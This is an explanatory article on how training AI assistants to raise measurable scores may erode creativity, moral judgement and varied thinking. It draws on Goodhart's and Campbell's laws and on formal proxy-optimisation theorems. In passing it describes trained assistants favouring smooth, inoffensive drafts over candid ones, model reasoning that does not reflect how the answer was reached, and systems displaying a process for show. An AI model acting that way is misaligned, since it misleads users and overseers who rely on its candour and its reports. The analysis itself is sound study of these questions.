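# How optimising AI for measurable scores can neglect creativity, moral judgement and independent thought

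## Using AI to think, and how AI systems are scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and most people use one through a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that more than one billion people use these models each week, most commonly for writing, editing and generating ideas. Developers build the assistants by raising scores, such as the share of maths problems a model solves or how often raters prefer its answers. Some researchers and philosophers argue that this approach reduces creativity, moral judgement and other goods that the scores don't measure in what the systems produce. They argue that people who think with the systems then lose some of these goods too, and grow more alike in their thinking. Others answer that the effect is small, limited to style,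 or caused by something other than the pursuit of scores.

### One assistant, three users

A *cognitive instrument* is an AI system that a person uses to do or assist their own thinking, such as writing, judging, searching or generating ideas. The definition depends on how the system is used, so the same model is a cognitive instrument when an accountant asks it whether a client's explanation is plausible, but not when it sorts a warehouse's invoices overnight.

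A student writing an essay on whether money leads to happiness might ask an AI writing assistant for the main arguments. A manager assessing an employee whose work has slipped might paste in her notes and ask for a draft. A scientist reviewing a conference paper might ask for a list of its weaknesses. Each of these tasks involves a judgement, whether about what makes a life go well, what is fair to say of a colleague, or how good a piece of research is. Help with the wording can gradually become help with the judgement, and the user may find it hard to see where that happens.

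People vary widely in how much work they hand over to AI. Abdulhai and colleagues put the student's question to 100 people in a randomised trial. Of the 55 who could use an AI assistant however they liked, 28 generated less than 40 per cent of their text with it, and 12 refused to have it generate their essay. The rest relied on it heavily. Some people wanted ideas or arguments, some wrote a first paragraph and had the assistant finish, some wrote everything themselves and asked for criticism, and some asked for the whole essay. According to an analysis that Abdulhai and colleagues cite, language models also generated or heavily edited 21 per cent of the peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue.

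In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) write that using AI in these ways lightens people's mental load, speeds up their work and lets them try out half-formed ideas without fear of being judged. They add that these immediate benefits help to explain why users reward the behaviour that produces them. Developers then feed those rewards back into training.

### How an assistant is made

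Training begins with **text prediction**. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and have it predict each one from those before it. The score is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Training raises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a text in order, and the bar means "given". Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes it as the foundation to which developers then add the other kinds of training. The product is a *base model*, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training practice, calls this state "knowledge without behavior". If the student types in her essay question, a base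 model may well continue with more essay questions, because exam papers list one question after another.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, developers collect example instructions with good answers and train the base model on them. The score is now the probability the model gives to the example answer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this as the phase in which a model learns to recognise instructions and respond to them. The student who asks for an essay now gets one, but whether people like it depends on the examples, and good examples take a long time to write.

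It is much quicker to compare two answers than to write one, and **preference training** exploits this. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and raters say which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices, and it supplies a score for any new answer. Finally they adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains, they usually subtract a penalty that keeps the assistant near its starting point. In symbols, training raises the average of

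r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the assistant in training, π₀ is a fixed reference copy, KL is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a small β the assistant can move a long way in pursuit of the score. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant straight from the comparisons.

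According to the textbook, raters in the InstructGPT work of 2022 preferred models trained on human feedback to much larger base models. The textbook also notes some weaknesses in the data. A comparison can hide how strongly the rater felt, so a slight preference and a strong one may be recorded the same way. Many developers now use another language model as the rater, which is cheap at scale but may pass on that model's biases. Companies also keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

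**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers** replaces the rater with a program. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code many times, the program tests each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The score is the expected success rate. *What Broke & Why* compares the procedure to a sculptor, because it reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one that never occurs. The method suits problems with a right answer, but no program can check whether the manager's assessment was fair.

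Not every system goes through these stages in this order. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and for agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). Most developers also keep much of their training recipe private, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage, checkpoint and dataset for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their base model was first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then on 100 billion more chosen to improve code, maths and general knowledge. The team deliberately mixed some instructions and worked reasoning into this second set. So even the text-prediction stage was designed partly with later scores in mind, and a modern base model is not a plain sample of what people write. The reasoning version then went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference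 optimisation and reinforcement learning, and improved at each stage. The reinforcement learning also included prompts without a checkable answer.

The largest commercial developers describe broader aims. Anthropic states that, after training its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 to predict text, it aimed to make the model an assistant that behaves according to the values in a written "constitution". It also pays crowd workers for tasks that include "preference selection". A company can therefore describe in detail the character it wants a model to have and still rely partly on comparisons between answers to produce it.

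### Where the pressure comes from

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody actually wants, as a rater's choice stands in for a helpful answer. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high values of a proxy. Training applies it most obviously, since every update to the model is a small step up some score. Developers apply more when they choose between versions. Ettinger and colleagues ran each later stage of training several times with different settings, and they used evaluations to choose final checkpoints of the base model. Their main results cover sixteen benchmarks under the headings of maths, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat, with no heading for originality or moral judgement.

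Offering an assistant as a product creates another pressure on how it is trained. Once people are using it, the company can collect their ratings of its answers and track how long they stay (engagement) and whether they return (retention). Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, argue that current training relies heavily on conversational ratings, pairwise comparisons and other signs of immediate satisfaction. They say this assumes that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. Their evidence on engagement and retention comes from an older technology, the recommender systems that choose posts and videos. Platforms first tuned these systems for clicks, views and likes, found that such signals often diverged from users' longer-term interests, and moved to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by retention and sustained engagement.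 Denton and colleagues warn against repeating this with chat assistants. A company that sells subscriptions has an evident reason to care about retention, which makes the pressure likely but doesn't show how much it shapes any particular model.

Users also face pressure from their own institutions. The student wants a grade. The manager has a dozen assessments to finish by Friday, and her employer can count them more easily than it can judge their fairness. The scientist's career depends on papers and citations, so the incentive to use AI looks large. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues in which researchers who used AI had three to five times the output and citations. This pressure affects the model indirectly, through what people ask it for and which answers they accept. Their approval can then return to the developer as a rating. Such pressure is far older than AI,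 and most of what scholars know about the pursuit of scores comes from institutions like these.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply as a guide to controlling inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country tended to pick the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he proposed a law that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He says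 the best place to find it is the reprint of his conference paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version that most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the spread of audit in British universities. She was adapting a line by Keith Hoskin, who had written about the history of accountability the year before. Strathern's wording is broader than Goodhart's, since it covers any measure and any target, and people now use the name *Goodhart's law* in this broader sense.

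The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached an idea similar to Goodhart's law by a different route, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* that he arguably has scholarly precedence. Versions of Campbell's law date back to 1969, but the standard one comes from a mid-1970s paper on evaluating social programmes. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," Campbell wrote, the more it will attract "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

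He gave several examples, though he called his evidence predominantly anecdotal. In Texarkana, on the Texas–Arkansas border, schools paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, they conducted quick, ineffective interviews. Where police forces were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more old burglaries, including some he had probably not committed.

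The argument that scores make AI systems less creative depends on a claim that is in Campbell's law but not in Goodhart's. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide, which can happen without harm to the thing measured. If every student learns to write in the way examiners reward, grades may become useless to an employer looking for the best writers, even though the students write as well as they ever did. Campbell added that the pressure also damages the underlying activity, as it did in the employment office.

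### The argument in five premises

The case against building cognitive instruments by raising scores comes down to five premises:

1. Strong pressure on measurable scores shapes the AI systems in question.
2. Those scores miss some goods or capture them poorly.
3. The pressure lowers those goods.
4. People who think with the systems take over the result.
5. Because many people use a few similar systems, thinking grows alike.

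The manager's assistant went through preference training, in which raters compared answers by strangers to strangers' questions (premise 1). The raters could judge whether a draft was clear and courteous but not whether it was fair to a particular employee, so fairness here is an *unmeasured value*, a good that matters and that the proxy leaves out or captures poorly (premise 2). The training then favours smooth, inoffensive drafts over candid ones (premise 3). The manager signs the draft, and after a year of signing such drafts she has come to think of an assessment as the kind of thing the assistant writes (premise 4). Managers at a thousand other firms do the same with the same two or three assistants, so their assessments become more alike, as do their ideas of what an assessment is for (premise 5).

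Each step in this argument could fail, and the step from premise 2 to premise 3 is the easiest to take without noticing. Optimising for a score that omits a good may leave that good unharmed, or even improve it by accident. For example, training an assistant to give clear answers can also make it more honest about what it does not know. For the omitted good to decline, some mechanism must reduce it. One such mechanism is *crowding out*, in which effort or resources move from the unmeasured good to the measured one. There is also a theorem on the conditions under which optimisation drives down the goods that an objective omits.

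Premise 4 is about people, so evidence about models cannot establish it. The student may find a bland draft irritating and discover what she thinks by arguing with it, or she may come to want whatever gets the grade. Philosophers call the second outcome *value capture*, in which a simplified public measure of a person's values replaces the rich values themselves.

Premise 5 requires fewer assumptions than the others. If a million students consulted the same tutor, their essays might come to resemble one another even if the tutor were wise, inventive and under no pressure from any score. Growing similarity among people who use AI is therefore weak evidence that the pursuit of scores has caused it.

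## What makes a value hard to measure

Whether a value goes unmeasured depends on the score as well as on the value itself. A debating judge's mark measures the quality of an argument, for example, but a spelling test doesn't. One way to find out whether a score misses a value is to look for two pieces of work that earn the same score but show the value to different degrees. If such pairs are common and the differences matter, the score doesn't measure the value.

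Some values go unmeasured only because nobody has added a measure, and somebody could do so quickly. Others are hard to measure. They may take a lot of effort to observe or become visible only years later. They may belong to a set of works rather than any single work, or depend on how somebody reached a result. People may also disagree about them. These causes need different remedies, and more than one applies to many values.

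### Five ways a good escapes a score

An employer can count an employee's reports much more cheaply than it can find out whether she helped a new colleague through a difficult first month. Muller (2018), a historian, gives mentoring and cooperation as examples of qualities that organisations can evaluate, but only by using judgement. Two employees might file the same number of reports even though only one taught the newcomer anything. A manager who works beside them knows which one did, but the head office sees only the number of reports. Raters who compare an AI assistant's answers are in the head office's position. To tell whether a draft assessment is fair to an employee, they would have to learn about her year's work, and nobody pays them to do that. Cost is the easiest of the five obstacles to overcome, because the evidence exists and someone could collect it.

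When a benefit takes a long time to appear, there is no evidence of it yet to measure. Muller describes chief executives who raise quarterly profits by cutting research and staff development. Two companies can report the same profits this spring even though one has just closed the laboratory that would have supplied its products in ten years. Delay is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, which needs many scored attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where the method is hard to apply. A developer who can't wait years for each result has to use an early sign of success, such as a reviewer's opinion of the plan, as a proxy.

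Variety is the clearest example of a value that belongs to a set of answers rather than a single one. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, write a love story about a nurse many times. When the opening left the nurse's gender open, the model defaulted to a woman in a heterosexual relationship. Even when the opening mentioned a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the story to make the nurse female. A reader who saw only one of these stories would have nothing to object to, because the pattern appears only across many. The reward model described earlier has the same limitation, since it scores one answer to one prompt. If a developer averaged its scores over a hundred stories, a hundred copies of the highest-scoring story would average higher than a hundred different ones. The penalty that keeps an assistant near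 its starting point counteracts this, but it preserves whatever variety the starting point had, good or bad.

A developer could score the whole set instead, but would then have to decide which differences count, and people disagree about that. Rios-Sialer describes diversity roughly as the average rarity of a set's members, where an output is rare if the model seldom produces it or anything like it. One way to write the rarity of output i is

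1 / (sᵢ₁p₁ + sᵢ₂p₂ + … + sᵢₙpₙ)

where pⱼ is the share of output j in the set and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between outputs i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same). Suppose four students write about money and happiness, each in a distinctive vocabulary, and all make the same argument. Someone who cares about vocabulary sets the similarity between different essays at 0, so each essay has a rarity of 4 and the average is 4, the highest possible. Someone who cares about arguments sets it at 1, and the average falls to 1, the lowest possible. Rios-Sialer's remedy is to have the people affected state which differences matter to them before anyone calculates. That brings the disagreement into the open but doesn't settle it.

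Averaging people's ratings can hide disagreement. If half the readers give a poem ten out of ten and half give it zero, it gets the same average score as a poem that everyone rates five.

Finally, the value of a result may lie in how somebody reached it. If a friend writes your apology for you, it may be worth very little even if the words are perfect. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) makes the much broader claim that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished product is only a trace of this activity. It calls two systems "weakly equivalent" if they produce the same outputs, and "strongly equivalent" to the extent that they share seven features of process: making and revising many attempts, returning to the work over time, tolerating uncertainty, responding when the material resists, deciding which problems are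 worth pursuing, answering to other people, and being changed by the practice.

Their test case is Centaur, a language model that other researchers fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices on unfamiliar tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Yet it often still matched people's choices after researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, which suggests that it wasn't relying on their meaning. A score for correct predictions would not have revealed this. How an answer is reached can matter even if it isn't what makes something intelligent. Few patients care how a chemist arrived at a working vaccine, but a teacher who sets an essay usually wants the student to have thought the question through.

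### Creativity

Psychologists usually define creativity as novelty together with value. A random string of letters is new but worthless, and a correct sum is valuable but not new, so neither is creative. All five obstacles apply to creativity. Novelty depends on what a work is compared with, since an idea can be new to a student but familiar to her teacher. People disagree about value, and sometimes recognise it only decades later. Judging a work well may take an expert, which is expensive. And an essay that looks original is not creative if the student copied it from an obscure book.

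A computer can measure one aspect of novelty exactly. The *surprisal* of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token after the preceding ones, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Hua and Raley (2026), in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, argue that this kind of calculation can never distinguish error from invention. Their example is a plausible news story about a herd of four-horned unicorns in the Andes, written by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. A fabricated citation may be just as improbable as the unicorns, so the probabilities can't show which is an error and which is an invention.

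Hua and Raley are right about surprisal, but their claim that no single number can capture whether an improbable phrase means anything is harder to accept in full. A good critic's mark out of ten is a single number that gives some information about whether a strange poem works. Surprisal leaves out the value half of the definition, which a developer could try to measure by asking readers.

Psychologists have tried to measure creativity with expert panels. Teresa Amabile developed the best-known version, the consensual assessment technique, in the early 1980s. Participants all make the same kind of thing, such as a collage or a short poem, and people who know the field rate the results for creativity. The raters work independently, without being given a definition of creativity, and judge the works relative to one another. The researchers then check how closely the ratings agree and average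 them.

The method draws on knowledge that experts can't fully put into rules. But experts may agree because they trained in the same tradition, and then they may all undervalue a work that breaks with it. Their ratings also apply only within one batch, so a poem rated highly among schoolchildren's poems may get a low mark among professionals'. For the same reason, a panel that reads thirty essays can't notice that thirty thousand others make the same point.

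**Divergent-thinking tests** are much cheaper. In the most familiar one, which J. P. Guilford made popular in the 1960s, people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Scorers count the answers (fluency) and the categories they fall into (flexibility), and check how few other people gave each answer (originality). They may also give credit for detail (elaboration).

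These counts largely leave out the value of an idea. "Put it in soup" is a rare use for a brick, so a scorer who looks only at rarity has to reward it. Longer lists also tend to contain more rare answers, so the originality score partly measures speed. The test ends before the stage where a writer or scientist chooses one idea and spends months making it work. The test also works poorly for language models, because the scoring was meant to compare people who had the same few minutes, and a model can list hundreds of uses in seconds. Experiments on people who write with AI use versions of both methods, so their findings about creativity have some of the same gaps.

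### Moral judgement

Suppose two managers each decide not to dismiss an employee whose work has slipped. One noticed that the problem began when the firm doubled his caseload, and she can explain why that makes dismissal unfair. The other never dismisses anyone in December. If keeping him is right, both decided correctly, but only the first showed moral judgement in the fuller sense, which is the capacity to see what matters in a situation, weigh it and give reasons. A test that compares answers with a key would give both full marks, because the two managers are, in Richardson and colleagues' terms, weakly equivalent.

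Changing the case can help to tell them apart. If the firm had halved the caseload instead, the first manager might decide differently, but the second would not. If only the employee's name changed, neither manager's decision should change. An examiner can learn far more from how a person or a model responds to many such variations than from a single verdict. But the examiner has to decide which changes are morally relevant. That requires the same moral judgement the test is meant to measure, so the examiner's blind spots affect which answers count as correct.

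Another approach is to score the reasons people give, but disagreement about what is good can lead to disagreement about how to score them. Starting in the 1950s, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg interviewed people about dilemmas such as whether a man may steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. He scored their reasoning, not whether they favoured the theft, and ranked reasoning from universal principles highest. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg had built his scale from interviews with boys and men, and that it undervalued reasoning about care and relationships.

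Kohlberg's interviews were slow to score, so in the 1970s James Rest devised a quicker test, in which people rate and rank a ready-made list of considerations. Rest included some statements that sounded lofty but meant nothing, to catch people who chose statements for how they sounded. Testing a language model calls for at least as much caution, because its training has rewarded it for text that raters like. Richardson and colleagues report that models' written reasoning often doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer, and that this can be worse in larger models. A grader who reads a model's reasons may therefore be grading text that doesn't show how the model reached its answer. People also make up reasons after they have decided.

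METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried a task that comes closer to testing the ability to make moral judgements than the judgements themselves. According to Newsroom America, it had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. This tests whether a model can tell good reasons from bad ones, which is an important part of moral judgement. But a model could do this well and still miss the most important fact in a manager's untidy notes.

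### Rubrics, panels and AI judges

Someone who builds evaluations might reply that these difficulties are reasons to build better evaluations. An expert who can recognise a fair assessment or an inventive essay can write down what she looks for as a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. A panel can apply the rubric, or a language model can at a fraction of the cost. Developers already train models on some prompts that have no checkable answer, as the Olmo 3 team did.

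Each obstacle can be partly overcome. An AI judge lowers the cost, and a diversity measure can score a whole set of outputs. Where people disagree, a developer can record each group's ratings separately. Where the value lies in the process, Richardson and colleagues propose "process audits", which would rate people and machines on the same tasks across the seven features. Delay is the hardest obstacle to overcome, because we can only forecast how people will see a work in twenty years.

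The usual reply is that each of these measures is a new proxy. A rubric rewards what its writer foresaw, so it can miss creative work, which is often good in ways nobody foresaw. Muller argues similarly that goals specified in advance leave little room for initiative or risk-taking in organisations. An AI judge learns from human ratings and can pick up the raters' habits as well as their insight. A process audit could reward drafts and second thoughts that a system produced for show. Richardson and colleagues themselves recognise this danger, and distinguish systems that carry out a process from systems that only display one.

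This reply is correct, but it proves less than it may seem to. An arithmetic exam is also a proxy, and a very good one. Proxies differ in how closely they track the value they stand for, and a fairness rubric that catches most unfair drafts would be a real improvement on having none. To show that the new measures fail, a critic has to show that they stop tracking that value when AI is optimised for them.

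How well a measure works depends heavily on how people use it. Muller contrasts practitioners who use data to improve their own work with managers who use it to reward and punish. Surgeons who compare their success rates in private can learn from one another. When the rates become public and affect income and reputation, some surgeons refuse patients with complicated conditions, whose operations are more likely to go badly. The success rate is the same statistic in both settings, and it doesn't account for how hard the cases were in either. Similarly, a panel's ratings may be a reliable check on a finished model but become less reliable once developers train on them. Developers could therefore keep some measures out of training, although choosing between versions by their results would still optimise for those measures to some extent.

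### Are open-ended tasks falling behind?

If easily computed scores shape AI systems most, the systems should improve fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer. Researchers disagreed in November 2026 about how far this had happened.

METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also found that models performed much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. It finds progress both on tasks with checkable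 answers and on tasks that are hard to score.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Some of METR's results are similar. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs clearly useful.

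METR's finding of progress on hard-to-score work doesn't refute the claim of a chasm, because models can improve on both kinds of task while the gap between them grows. The remaining disagreement is about relative speed, which is hard to settle because the two kinds of task have no common unit. Time horizons are measured on a scale, while papers are only accepted or rejected. Agents' papers could get much better for a year and still be rejected, so the reviewers' decisions would show no progress. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would need comparable reviewers to grade open-ended work at several dates.

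Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for the idea of a gap between skills that are easy to measure and those that are not. The research group found that progress had sped up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. It noted that AI companies had singled out programming and mathematics for improvement, and that both are natural targets for reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. This fits the idea that training effort goes where results are easy to score.

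However, ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents performed unevenly in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and, without human help, completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Programs can usually test code automatically, so these failures probably have more to do with the difficulty of the tasks than with measurement.

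Even performance on checkable tasks becomes hard to measure once models solve nearly all of them. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR has since added longer tasks, which helps when a test is too easy but doesn't help measure a value the test never covered.

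Neither side of this dispute claims that models are getting worse at open-ended work. A quality can improve every year and still lag behind others because developers put less effort into it. The third premise of the argument against optimising for scores is that the pressure reduces the qualities the scores miss. Slower progress in those qualities isn't enough to establish this, because the premise requires that the same systems would have had more of them under less pressure.

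## What happens to a good the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) contains a mathematical version of the claim that pressure on a score lowers the goods it leaves out. In the paper's model, a person cares about several things but gives a machine a score that covers only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine raises the score as high as possible, everything the score leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. Whether this applies to a writing assistant depends on how far the optimisation goes and whether the goods in question compete for the same resources.

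### The model

The model describes a state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each *attribute* the person cares about. For a piece of writing, the attributes might be clarity, courtesy, originality and moral judgement. A value function U gives the worth of each state, and it rises if any attribute rises while the others stay the same. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function. C also rises with every attribute, so more of any good uses up resources. Each attribute has a lower bound.

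The machine optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. It moves through possible states, and the proxy reaches or converges to the highest value the constraint allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about which states it passes through, so the model covers many training methods.

Their own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they score only revenue and engagement quality. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The same arithmetic can describe a writing assistant:

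value = clarity + courtesy + originality + moral judgement

clarity² + courtesy² + originality² + moral judgement² ≤ 100

No attribute can fall below zero. Because the attributes are squared, each extra point of one is harder to gain than the one before. Raters judge clarity and courtesy, so the proxy is the sum of those two. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real trade-offs inside an assistant.

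### Why omitted goods fall to their minimum

Suppose the assistant has settled in the highest-scoring state, and originality, which the score leaves out, is still above its lower bound.

1. Lower originality slightly. The score stays the same, because it doesn't depend on originality.
2. The cost falls, because cost depends on every attribute. Some resources are now free.
3. Use them to raise clarity. Cost changes continuously, so a small enough rise stays within the limit.
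4. The score is now higher than before, so the assistant had not reached the highest possible score after all.

This contradicts the starting assumption. The same argument applies to every omitted attribute, so all of them must be at their lower bounds when the score is highest.

The trade can be very bad. In the state (7, 7, 1, 1), with the attributes in the order above, the squares add up to 100 and the score is 14. Reducing originality from 1 to 0 frees enough resources to raise clarity from 7 to about 7.07. An optimiser that responds only to the score will make this trade because it raises the score by 0.07, even though it lowers the value by 0.93.

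The proxy in this example measures clarity and courtesy perfectly, so all the harm comes from what it leaves out. But the theorem describes only the end state, not how long it takes to get there, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the end state may not be bad.

### One end point, two starting points

Suppose the assistant starts at (3, 3, 6, 6). Its drafts are blunt and a little muddled, but original and perceptive. One route to the highest score passes through these states:

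| State | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 6 | 18 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6.5, 6.5, 2.8, 2.8) | 13 | 18.6 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation helps. It reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, but continues past it because the score can still rise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain such turning points with an attribute's *sensitivity*, the value gained per unit of resources spent on it. Here an attribute at level x has sensitivity 1/(2x). At the start that is 1/6 for clarity and 1/12 for originality, so moving resources from originality to clarity adds value. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all the sensitivities are equal, and moving more resources the same way reduces value.

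The harm also comes late. Along this route, the value doesn't fall below its starting level of 18 until the score reaches about 13.4. The value then falls by almost 4 points as the score rises by its last 0.8 points.

Now suppose the assistant starts at (3, 3, 3, 3), mediocre in every respect and worth 12. The highest score is at the same end point, worth 14.1, so optimisation improves things overall. But value can still decline after an initial rise. The assistant starts with enough spare resources to raise clarity and courtesy to 6.4 each without reducing the other two attributes. That state is worth 18.8, and most of the gain is lost if optimisation continues to the end.

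Comparisons between a finished assistant and its base model can mislead in the same way. A base model that answers an essay question with more essay questions leaves plenty of room for improvement. A better finished assistant would show that the training as a whole was worth doing, but not that the last part of it was.

### The compactness theorem

Since the same end point can be better or worse than the start, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that guarantees harm. It concerns the states that are affordable and worth at least some amount u:

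{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

The condition requires this set to be *compact* for every u, ignoring the lower bounds. A compact set contains its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any direction therefore makes it either infeasible or worth less than u.

By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if incomplete proxies can do unlimited harm. This means that for any proxy that omits an attribute, and any level of value u, however low, optimisation eventually brings the value down to u or below if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

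The proof that the condition leads to harm uses the same trade as before. Among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest score, because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set. From that state, the optimiser can lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise a scored one. The new score is higher than that of any feasible state worth at least u, so an optimiser that continues towards the highest score must end up in a state worth less than u.

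This describes how bad the outcome can be, whereas the earlier theorem showed only where the omitted attributes end up. The assistant's numbers can't illustrate it, because squares grow again below zero, so a fall from −1 to −2 would use up resources instead of freeing them. *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a better example. It has two attributes, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The value is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. If y can't go below 0, optimisation ends with a value of about 4.25. The final value is about 3.3 if y can fall to −1, and about −5.7 if it can fall to −10.

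### Too weak and too strong

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail. In one way it is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee that anything gets worse. Under the theorem, optimisation leads to harm if the lower bounds are low enough, but the bounds may not be that low. In Neth's example, optimisation that starts from (2, 2) raises the value from 4 to 4.25. The lower bound on y prevents further losses, just as the bounds at zero did for the assistant that started at (3, 3, 3, 3). Compactness holds for every starting point, so it can't explain why one start leads to harm and another to improvement.

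In another way, the compactness condition is too strong, because it rules out any value function with a floor, meaning a limit to how bad things can get. An essay can be worthless, but it is hard to see how one could be infinitely bad. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks states in the same order. Optimising x leads to the same state as before, and people who preferred (3, 3) to that state still do. But the compactness condition now fails, so the theorem no longer predicts unlimited harm.

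Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is right about unlimited harm, which is impossible when value has a lower bound. But someone worried about dull essays or unfair assessments is concerned with ordinary harm, which Neth addresses with two other conditions.

**Minimal Balance** holds if, in every possible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. It holds for the assistant, whose best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), because originality there is 5. So fully optimising the proxy can't produce the best state. Neth calls the shortfall the *ideal proxy loss*, which here is 20 − 14.1, or 5.9. Finding out what people really value and optimising for that would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 5.9 units of value.

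**Actual Balance** compares the end of optimisation with the start. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. The best state with no originality is (5.77, 5.77, 0, 5.77), worth 17.3. The start at (3, 3, 6, 6) is worth 18, so Actual Balance holds and full optimisation is certain to make things worse. The start at (3, 3, 3, 3) is worth only 12, so the condition fails.

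Actual Balance is enough to guarantee harm but isn't necessary for it. An assistant that starts at (4, 4, 4, 4), worth 16, doesn't meet the condition, because 16 is less than 17.3, but its value still falls to 14.1.

Both conditions are practical for goods that are hard to measure, such as originality, because neither requires a numerical score. Minimal Balance requires only a view about which states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of the starting state against the alternatives. In Neth's example, a university department that counts publications may do well to accept slightly less significant papers if it publishes many more of them, but no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing significance altogether. Neth uses such cases to explain why value capture, a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, is often harmful.

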